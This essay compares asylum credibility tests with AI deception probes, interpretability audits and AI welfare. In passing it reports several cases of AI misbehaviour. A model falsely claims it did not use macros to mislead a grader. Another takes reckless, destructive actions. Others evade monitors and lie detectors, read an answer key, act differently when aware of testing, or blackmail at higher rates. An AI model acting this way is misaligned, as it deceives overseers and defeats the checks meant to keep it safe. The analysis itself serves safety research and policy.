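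Another problem is that role-play can be mistaken for lying. In one honesty test, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent who is guarding a secure facility and has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, gave a false assurance and included stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. This would count as a lie under the test, though it reads like fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who was likely to have written such prompts, it very often named an AI safety researcher.

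The same doubt applies to a well-known test in which a model plays a trading bot, receives an inside tip and then has to report to its boss. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used it in their 2025 work on deception probes. A probe that does well on this test may have detected either deception or a model playing a deceptive character.

A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, expecting it to lie about its identity. Gemini kept to the new identity under most questioning, whereas it almost always dropped the roles from the honesty test when told to stop role-playing. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, so the answer "I am Qwen" would be false but honest.

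An asylum official also lacks ground truth, but there is normally a fact about whether the applicant is gay, and the official knows that the applicant wants to stay. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, and several accounts of them may predict its behaviour equally well. Smith and colleagues think that in the worst case there may be no definite answer about which account is correct.

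They considered several ways around the problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If it states an intention to deceive, the label is fairly clear. But researchers who rely on written reasoning will label all unwritten deception as honest, and a probe would be most useful for detecting unwritten deception. Models that act as agents offer better evidence, because their actions can contradict their words. A programming agent might report that it ran a test when the records show it didn't. Even then, the false report could be a habit that training happened to reward.

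### From planted deception to deception that arises by itself

A probe might catch nearly every lie that researchers instruct a model to tell. It would reliably catch a model hiding an aim of its own only if both kinds of deception leave the same pattern in the activations. The probe may instead have learned to recognise the instruction to lie, which the model has just processed, or, where researchers deliberately trained the behaviour into the model, traces of that training. Deception that developed unnoticed in ordinary training would involve neither an instruction to lie nor training designed to produce it.

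A model's deceptions may have no internal pattern in common, because each could arise separately. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack. An opponent can recognise the attack and prepare for it, but there may be nothing inside the program that corresponds to it, because the program chooses each move through a separate search.

Probes may still work. Simple methods in machine learning often carry over to cases their designers never tried, and researchers can steer models fairly well with a direction taken from a single pair of prompts. But nobody can test whether a probe carries over to the deception that matters without trustworthy examples of it. Phallometry had a milder version of this problem. Researchers had tried it on volunteers, and Czech officials used it on frightened refugees, but it was at least possible to look for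 gay refugees with nothing at stake and test them. AI researchers have no agreed set of models known to have developed hidden aims on their own.

An alarm from a probe can still be a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that a model's stated aims are its real ones.

### Can a model report its own internal states?

If a model could report accurately on its own activations, its statements would be better evidence. Conversation alone can't show whether it does, because a true report and a plausible invention may use the same words. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic partly addressed this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted the activation pattern for a known concept into a model's activations, so that he could check the model's report against a concept he had chosen himself.

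Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 flagged the added concept in about 20 per cent of trials, according to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, and less capable models did much worse. Lindsey told the publication that the ability had "emerged without training". A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false reports when nothing had been added. It traced the ability to the stages of training that come after a model has learned to predict text. Detection improved by about 50 per cent when the researchers removed the internal directions associated with refusing requests, and by about 75 per cent when they added a pattern trained for the purpose. Models can therefore detect more than they ordinarily report.

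These results make it harder to dismiss everything a model outputs about itself as invention, but they fall well short of showing that a model can report its aims. An added concept is a sudden disturbance at a known moment, while an aim may be spread across the weights and affect only some decisions. The experiments also test whether a model can report a state, but a model trained to conceal its aims might be able to report them and still not do so.

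### What the audits of 2026 found

Developers now inspect the internals of new models when assessing them. The newest figures concern evaluation awareness, where a model treats a situation as a test. A model that behaves well when it does so may behave differently elsewhere. Dr MN avoided the same problem by visiting MH unannounced.

According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 showed evaluation awareness in 43 per cent of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5, all earlier models. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A transcript counts only if it scores at least 6, which requires the readings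 to connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29 per cent of transcripts, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. This earlier figure includes transcripts whether or not the awareness affected a choice, so comparing it with the later one doesn't show how much awareness has grown.

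Nobody can check these readings against a model's true belief, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect the belief and checked whether the readings changed. On Opus 4.6, their tool flagged two ordinary programming sessions (4 per cent), both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model had never mentioned a test. More realistic prompts generally lowered the readings. This is good evidence that the tool detects something real, but it doesn't show that the percentages are exact. In one evaluation the tool found less awareness of being tested than the model had stated openly.

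Audits have also found signs of concealment in particular cases. During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros (small stored programs). It used one anyway and added a line saying that it had not. Its written reasoning did not explain the line, but the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internals indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive. Both findings reveal more than the output did, but they concern individual actions, and the second involves the user's goals, so neither establishes a lasting hidden aim.

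Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The company bases this partly on its assessments of the models and partly on experience with earlier models and knowledge of how the models were trained. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

cheema objects that the November figures don't show what the awareness does. It might make a model more careful, or more willing to do something harmful because the situation seems unreal. Researchers could find out by weakening the internal signals of awareness and repeating the tests. Anthropic did weaken them in its audit of Opus 4.6, and in the three evaluations where awareness had been noticeable, both the hidden and the stated kind declined. For Mythos 5.2, cheema found little or no estimate of how much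 the model's behaviour would change.

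## Which limits from asylum law apply to inspecting AI

Some of the courts' objections to testing asylum seekers are about evidence. A test may measure the wrong thing, or its error rate may be unknown. These objections apply to any test, including a probe on a language model. Objections based on dignity, privacy and consent are meant to protect the person being tested, so they apply to a model only if it has interests of its own.

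The EU Court's judgments concern people, so applying them to AI is an argument by analogy, not a legal one. Philosophers have made a related comparison between monitoring an AI system's thoughts and monitoring a person's.

### A probe can learn the wrong thing

Phallometry measures blood flow as a stand-in for sexual orientation, and a Bible quiz partly measures schooling. A lie-detection probe can likewise measure something other than lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* asked a model for 7 + 6, told it to answer in square brackets, and compared its activations on a correct answer in round brackets, (13), with those on a wrong answer in square brackets, [11]. All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance at telling true answers from false ones, and the exception got another test completely backwards. The probes had apparently learned to detect obedience. Developers train models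 to be honest, so in ordinary examples a lie is usually also a failure to comply.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar problem. Its researchers inserted answers after different instructions. The answers stated nothing, so they could not be lies, but the probes still distinguished the instructions. Such a probe would be a poor guide to hidden aims, since a model that conceals an aim may follow instructions very well.

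Unlike an asylum office, AI researchers can often repair a fault once they find it. The team that designed the bracket test trained a new probe on examples that included instructions to give wrong answers. The new probe passed the bracket test perfectly, and when the model played characters such as a flat-earther, it ranked true answers above false ones about 98 per cent of the time. But on another model, an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar tests, yet failed badly on the characters. Probes evidently learn other stand-ins that nobody has identified yet, so the objection still applies.

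### Knowing the right answer

Researchers can plant an aim in a model and then test whether auditors find it. This is their biggest advantage over asylum officials, since no psychologist can create a sincere convert to test whether officials recognise him.

The advantage is smaller than it looks, because researchers know what they trained a model to do but not always what it learned. Smith and colleagues point out that training a model on documents about an invented fact doesn't always make the model believe it, especially if the fact is implausible. If researchers then train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer confirm it by asking. They can instead choose a belief that affects the model's behavior. For example, some models learned to treat the user as a man or a woman without admitting it, and their answers changed accordingly.

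Even complete knowledge of a model's training may not settle whether it is being deceptive. Smith and colleagues describe a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording. The researchers knew the reward and could see the behaviour, but they could not say whether a deception detector should raise an alarm.

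Failing to find something is weak evidence that it isn't there. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) warns against concluding that a model lacks a feature because no probe detected it, since a probe can show only some of what a model contains. The Hungarian asylum office made this mistake when it refused F because a psychologist had not confirmed that he was gay. The error harmed F himself, whereas a developer who made it would trust a model too readily and the harm would fall on other people.

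### Can researchers just ask?

In F, the EU Court considered the tests unnecessary partly because competent officials could interview the applicant. An interview with a model is weaker evidence, because the developer's training shaped the answers.

Some findings nonetheless favour less intrusive methods. The best tools in the AuditBench experiments used unusual prompts and did not read the model's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, cites work by Karvonen and colleagues on predicting how a model would behave if circumstances changed. Tools that read activations gave investigators no advantage over transcripts alone, so it would be harder to argue that inspection is necessary for that task.

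Smith and colleagues think that questioning often reveals what a model believes, provided the answers stay consistent when the questions change. But if the model is keeping up a lie, its answers may be consistent and false.

Interviews would be more useful if models had special knowledge of themselves. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) explains what that would require with the example of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A model might notice that its own text looks erratic and conclude that its temperature is high, but anyone else could conclude the same from that text. The model's report would add something if it could read the setting from its internal state more easily than an outsider could. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that if models become good at reporting their internal states,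 interpretability research may focus mainly on building "lie detectors" to check those reports. Inspection would then support the interview, much as hospital records can support an asylum applicant's account of a beating.

Questioning may not be the gentler method for a model. Recording activations doesn't change the computation, whereas a conversation changes what the model does next. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rejected the answers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. Its outputs expressed more frustration, and it read an answer key 38 percentage points more often, which the researchers counted as breaking the rules. They call their results preliminary. If the results hold up, a hostile interview could produce the misconduct it was meant to uncover, just as difficult questions may have produced the hesitation that a judge held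 against Chang Qiang Zhu.

### Agreement from a model trained to agree

F's consent was doubtful because the authority that asked for it also controlled his future. A developer has more power over its model, since it can train the model to accept or refuse inspection by rewarding that answer. The model's consent is therefore mainly evidence of how the developer trained it.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, examine consent through Emma, an imaginary computer emulation of a human brain. Her makers watch, deceive and alter her to ensure she is safe. They might try to make this acceptable by shaping her until she approves of it, but the shaping would have to start before she could agree to it. Her consent should also be informed, but her makers need to deceive her to test her. Her mind also keeps changing, so her agreement one day may not hold the next.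 Bradley and Saad add that harming someone for other people's benefit requires stronger evidence of consent, as when a person donates a kidney to a stranger.

Some philosophers are less troubled by values chosen by a maker. Petersen, whose work Bradley and Saad discuss, argues that it can be permissible to create artificial people who want above all to serve us. Nobody chooses their upbringing either. But a developer can determine how an AI will answer a particular request that the developer plans to make later, which parents can rarely do with a child.

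Consent therefore can't justify inspecting a model, but that doesn't make inspection wrong. If the model has no interests, there is nothing for consent to protect, but if it does, the developer, like the Hungarian state in F, has to show that the inspection is useful and proportionate, whether or not the model's output expresses consent.

### When a model objects

A model cannot stop researchers from reading its activations, so for now it could refuse only by objecting in its output or not cooperating in an interview. The Czech authorities could hold a refusal against an applicant, and a developer might be tempted to treat a model's objection the same way.

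A model's objection to inspection would be evidence of a hidden aim only if models with hidden aims objected more often than others, and nobody knows whether they do. Suppose that 5 per cent of models have hidden aims, and that 20 per cent of those object, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. Hidden aims would then be about twice as common among objectors as among all models, but about nine in ten objectors would still have none. A model that was good at concealment would presumably agree at once, to avoid attention.

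Objections to inspection can have many other sources, including fiction in the training data, an instruction to protect confidential information, and possibly messages from other AI agents. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread between agents, scored how strongly agents advocated AI welfare, and its criteria for the top score included telling future agents to take protective action. An agent that had read such messages might object to inspection on principle. An objection also does not establish that a model has interests. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), even a strong refusal to be deleted does not prove that a system has a self or welfare.

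The EU Court banned films of intimate acts as evidence in asylum claims, partly because one applicant's offer of such a film puts pressure on others to offer one too. Similar pressure could be useful among AI companies, which have trade secrets but no intimate lives for inspection to expose. If some companies let outsiders inspect their models, those that refuse will look worse and may feel obliged to follow.

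### The brain scan in United States v. Semrau

Brain-scan lie detection falls between phallometry and a probe, because the examiner reads signals from inside the subject's head, but the subject is a person with rights. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist who ran two companies providing psychiatric care in nursing homes, faced health-care fraud charges in the United States. According to ABA Journal's *In Case of First Impression, 6th Circuit Nixes Lie-Detecting MRI*, he offered the court a functional MRI scan as evidence that he was telling the truth when he said he had billed in good faith. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood flow in the brain.

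According to Quimbee's *United States v. Semrau*, Semrau's expert, Steven Laken, put the laboratory accuracy of his tests at 86 to 97 per cent. The trial judge excluded the evidence, and an appeals court upheld the exclusion in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Stranch, 2012). After one scan indicated that Semrau was being deceptive, Laken scanned him again with shorter questions and got a favourable result. He explained that when someone claims to be telling the truth, a finding of deception is right only 6 per cent of the time. If that figure is right, an unfavourable scan is almost no evidence of deception, and it is hard to see why a jury should give much weight to the favourable scan that replaced it.

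The law blog post *More on Semrau* (2012) welcomed the court's recognition that a test needs two error rates, one for truthful people and one for liars. Neither was known outside the laboratory, where volunteers lie because a researcher asks them to. *the new lie detector test* (2012) notes that even a supporter of the technology had raised the problem of using it in the real world. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) called excluding the test the right decision, at least given what was then known.

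The court also objected that the scan was "unilateral". Semrau had arranged it without telling the prosecutors, so he could have hidden a bad result. By the same reasoning, a developer's report that its model passed an inspection is more credible if the developer committed beforehand to publishing the result, or if outsiders ran the test.

Semrau wanted the scan, so the case raised no question of degrading him or invading his privacy. The court acknowledged that its objections would weaken as the technology improved. Day on Torts' *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* quotes it as accepting that the balance "may well lean" towards admitting some future method. The EU Court's 2014 ruling on tests of homosexuality did not leave that possibility open.

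### Mental privacy

More accurate scanners would make privacy a more pressing problem. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* reports that Chile and four American states have passed laws protecting direct recordings of nerve activity. The ethicists Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany consider these laws insufficient, because companies can combine such recordings with other data to infer someone's mental health or political allegiance. A law about recordings would not cover that inference, and it would not have helped F, whose psychologist used inkblots and a drawing. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026) proposes rules that apply whenever someone infers a mental state, whatever the source of the data.

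It is harder to say exactly what is wrong with the inference. *Neurorights versus externalism about mental content* distinguishes telepathy, in which someone views another person's thoughts directly, from the ordinary way people interpret one another. Scanners and probes can look like telepathy, but both produce signals that someone has to interpret. People guess at each other's thoughts all day without doing anything wrong, so inference alone can't have been the wrong in F. The problem was that officials pressured a man to reveal something intimate and then used the result against him.

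People can also have a privacy interest in a model's internals, whether or not the model has one. A chatbot may infer from a conversation that the user is gay, even if neither mentions it. If the chatbot's activations encode that guess, a probe could read it, and a government that imprisons gay people might want the result. A developer that stores activations for safety research should therefore protect them at least as carefully as the conversations.

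### Does inspection wrong the model?

In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims observed that many safety measures, including surveillance, deception, constraint and alteration, would raise serious ethical questions if used on humans or animals. They concluded that protecting people from AI systems is in moderately strong tension with treating those systems well, and recommended looking for measures that do both.

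One answer is that inspection wrongs no one. Nobody has shown that a language model feels anything, and its own statements about its feelings are poor evidence. Long told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that Claude was prone to describing loneliness between conversations, and that there are reasons to wonder, "Do you really, though?" Even if models have interests, privacy may not be among them. Humans need privacy because other people can shame, blackmail or punish them for what they reveal, and because being watched inhibits them. Recording a model's activations doesn't change its output. If researchers then retrain the model, any harm would come from the retraining rather than the inspection.

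Others accept inspection but want limits on it while the moral question is open. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* argues that moral consideration is compatible with oversight, interruption and correction. It recommends reversible edits, as few deletions as possible, and no incentives for systems to display distress. These precautions are a small burden compared with the mistake they guard against, and good records and reversible changes also improve experiments. *Understand, align, cooperate* goes further and argues that we don't have to choose between safety and welfare, because many of the best measures serve both. Reading internals might be one of them, since it could reveal a harmful state as well as a hidden aim. *AI Welfare Risks* sees a partial tension between the two, and identifies reinforcement learning and restrictions on behaviour as possible sources of harm.

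Bradley and Saad argue that inspection could wrong a being with interests. In their example, Emma's makers monitor her thoughts constantly, usually without her knowledge, and Bradley and Saad compare her to a citizen of a totalitarian state that watches what people think. Such a being could never consider a bad idea and reject it in private. Her makers can't easily plead self-defence, because they created the danger. Bradley and Saad also argue that her makers would have to justify inspecting her even if they doubted she was conscious. They think a 1 per cent chance that she has interests like a human's is enough to require this, since airlines and drinks companies may not impose risks anywhere near that high.

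This argument is strong for Emma, who is modelled on human brains. Bradley and Saad extend it to the near-term successors of today's language models, but they claim only that the probability for some of these is too high to ignore. The 1 per cent figure was for Emma. Their list of wrongs also includes destroying her, deceiving her and making her suffer, which all seem worse than reading her activations. For current models, the middle position looks most reasonable, with the strictest limits on experiments that alter, delete or distress a model and the lightest on those that only read it.

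Jhaveri and colleagues argue that the supposed tension does not justify safety researchers leaving welfare to the ethicists, because states resembling frustration or desperation affect what models do, whether or not anyone feels them. In one experiment they cite, researchers strengthened a direction associated with desperation in a model's activations, and the model's rate of blackmail in a test scenario rose from 22 to 72 per cent. Even a developer who is certain that models have no moral status therefore has reason to track such states.

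Dignity differs from privacy because EU law doesn't let a state weigh it against other interests. If a model had dignity, some experiments would be wrong however much they revealed. People usually assume that only a being that can feel humiliation can be degraded. *Artificial Persons* (2026) examines whether that assumption is needed, starting from the philosopher John Rawls's view that persons have two moral powers: a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good. If a system could have both without feeling anything, it might have a claim to respect even if it had no claim to comfort. Even then, courts would have to work out what degrades it, because reading the activations of a system with no body and no sense of shame has little in common with making a man watch pornography while a device measures his arousal.

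### Which mistake is worse

In asylum cases, a false rejection is usually much worse than a false acceptance, but with AI the reverse is true. A developer that distrusts a safe model loses time and money, but it can keep the weights and look again later. Trusting a dangerous model may cause large and irreversible harm, and the mistake applies to every copy of the model.

How sure a decision-maker should be before accepting a claim depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *a* be the harm of wrongly accepting, *r* the harm of wrongly refusing, and *p* the probability that the claim is genuine. Accepting does less expected harm than refusing when (1 − *p*)*a* < *pr*, or *p* > *a*/(*a* + *r*). If wrongly refusing a refugee is nine times as bad as wrongly accepting an impostor, officials should accept anyone with more than a 10 per cent chance of being genuine. If wrongly trusting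 a model is 99 times as bad as wrongly holding it back, a developer should trust it only when more than 99 per cent sure. These ratios are invented, but the contrast does not depend on the exact numbers.

Suppose a developer is 95 per cent sure that a model's stated aims are its real ones. Its inspection catches 80 per cent of hidden aims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound models. After an alarm, the chance of a hidden aim is about 30 per cent, so the alarm is probably false. Holding the model back is still right, whereas an asylum seeker with a 70 per cent chance of being genuine should plainly get protection. After a clean result, the developer is 98.8 per cent sure, which is short of 99. A test with these error rates would be indefensible in an asylum office but can be a useful alarm in a laboratory, provided that nobody treats a clean result as clearance.

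Moral status complicates the comparison. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) lists two further mistakes: neglecting AI systems that matter morally, and protecting ones that don't. If a wrongly flagged model has interests, retraining or deleting it might seriously harm it, but pausing it and keeping a copy would harm it much less. Wrongly trusting a model could also be bad for AI systems. *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* reports Carl Shulman's argument that an AI takeover might be even worse for AI welfare than human control.

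### If freedom depends on passing

At present an inspection mostly affects whether and how a company releases a product. If a legislature made an AI system's rights or wider freedom depend on passing one, the system would, much like an asylum applicant, have something to gain from a good result, and so would the company selling it. Either might learn to satisfy the test instead of meeting the standard behind it, as sellers of Pride photographs did. Developers could also cause this unintentionally. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave found in 2025 that when developers use a lie detector in training, a model may become more honest or may learn to evade the detector.

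If an AI system had to take a test to receive a benefit, a false alarm would harm the system, if it has interests, so the procedural protections of asylum law would begin to make sense. Inspectors would need to disclose their reasons for doubt and consider other explanations before deciding. Refusing the test could not count as a free choice, because it would mean giving up the benefit.

Some people would grant AI systems rights without waiting for proof of sincerity. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts about AI systems with minds, includes one respondent's view that contract, property and tort rights could make AI systems safer and improve their welfare. A system that can earn and own things may have less to gain from a conflict with people, whatever its private aims. The respondent doubted that humans would make sacrifices to grant rights unless they benefited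 too. Such rights would also give a deceptive system money and legal standing, so granting them risks that its incentives won't keep it cooperative.

In the case of JF, the Iranian who converted in Austria, the EU Court allowed states to deny an insincere convert refugee status, but not to send him back to persecution. Similarly, a developer could reasonably refuse an AI system access to money, weapons or its own weights until the developer had much better evidence of the system's aims. If the system can suffer, its protection from needless suffering shouldn't depend on what an inspection finds about those aims, because a being with hidden aims can suffer as much as an honest one.
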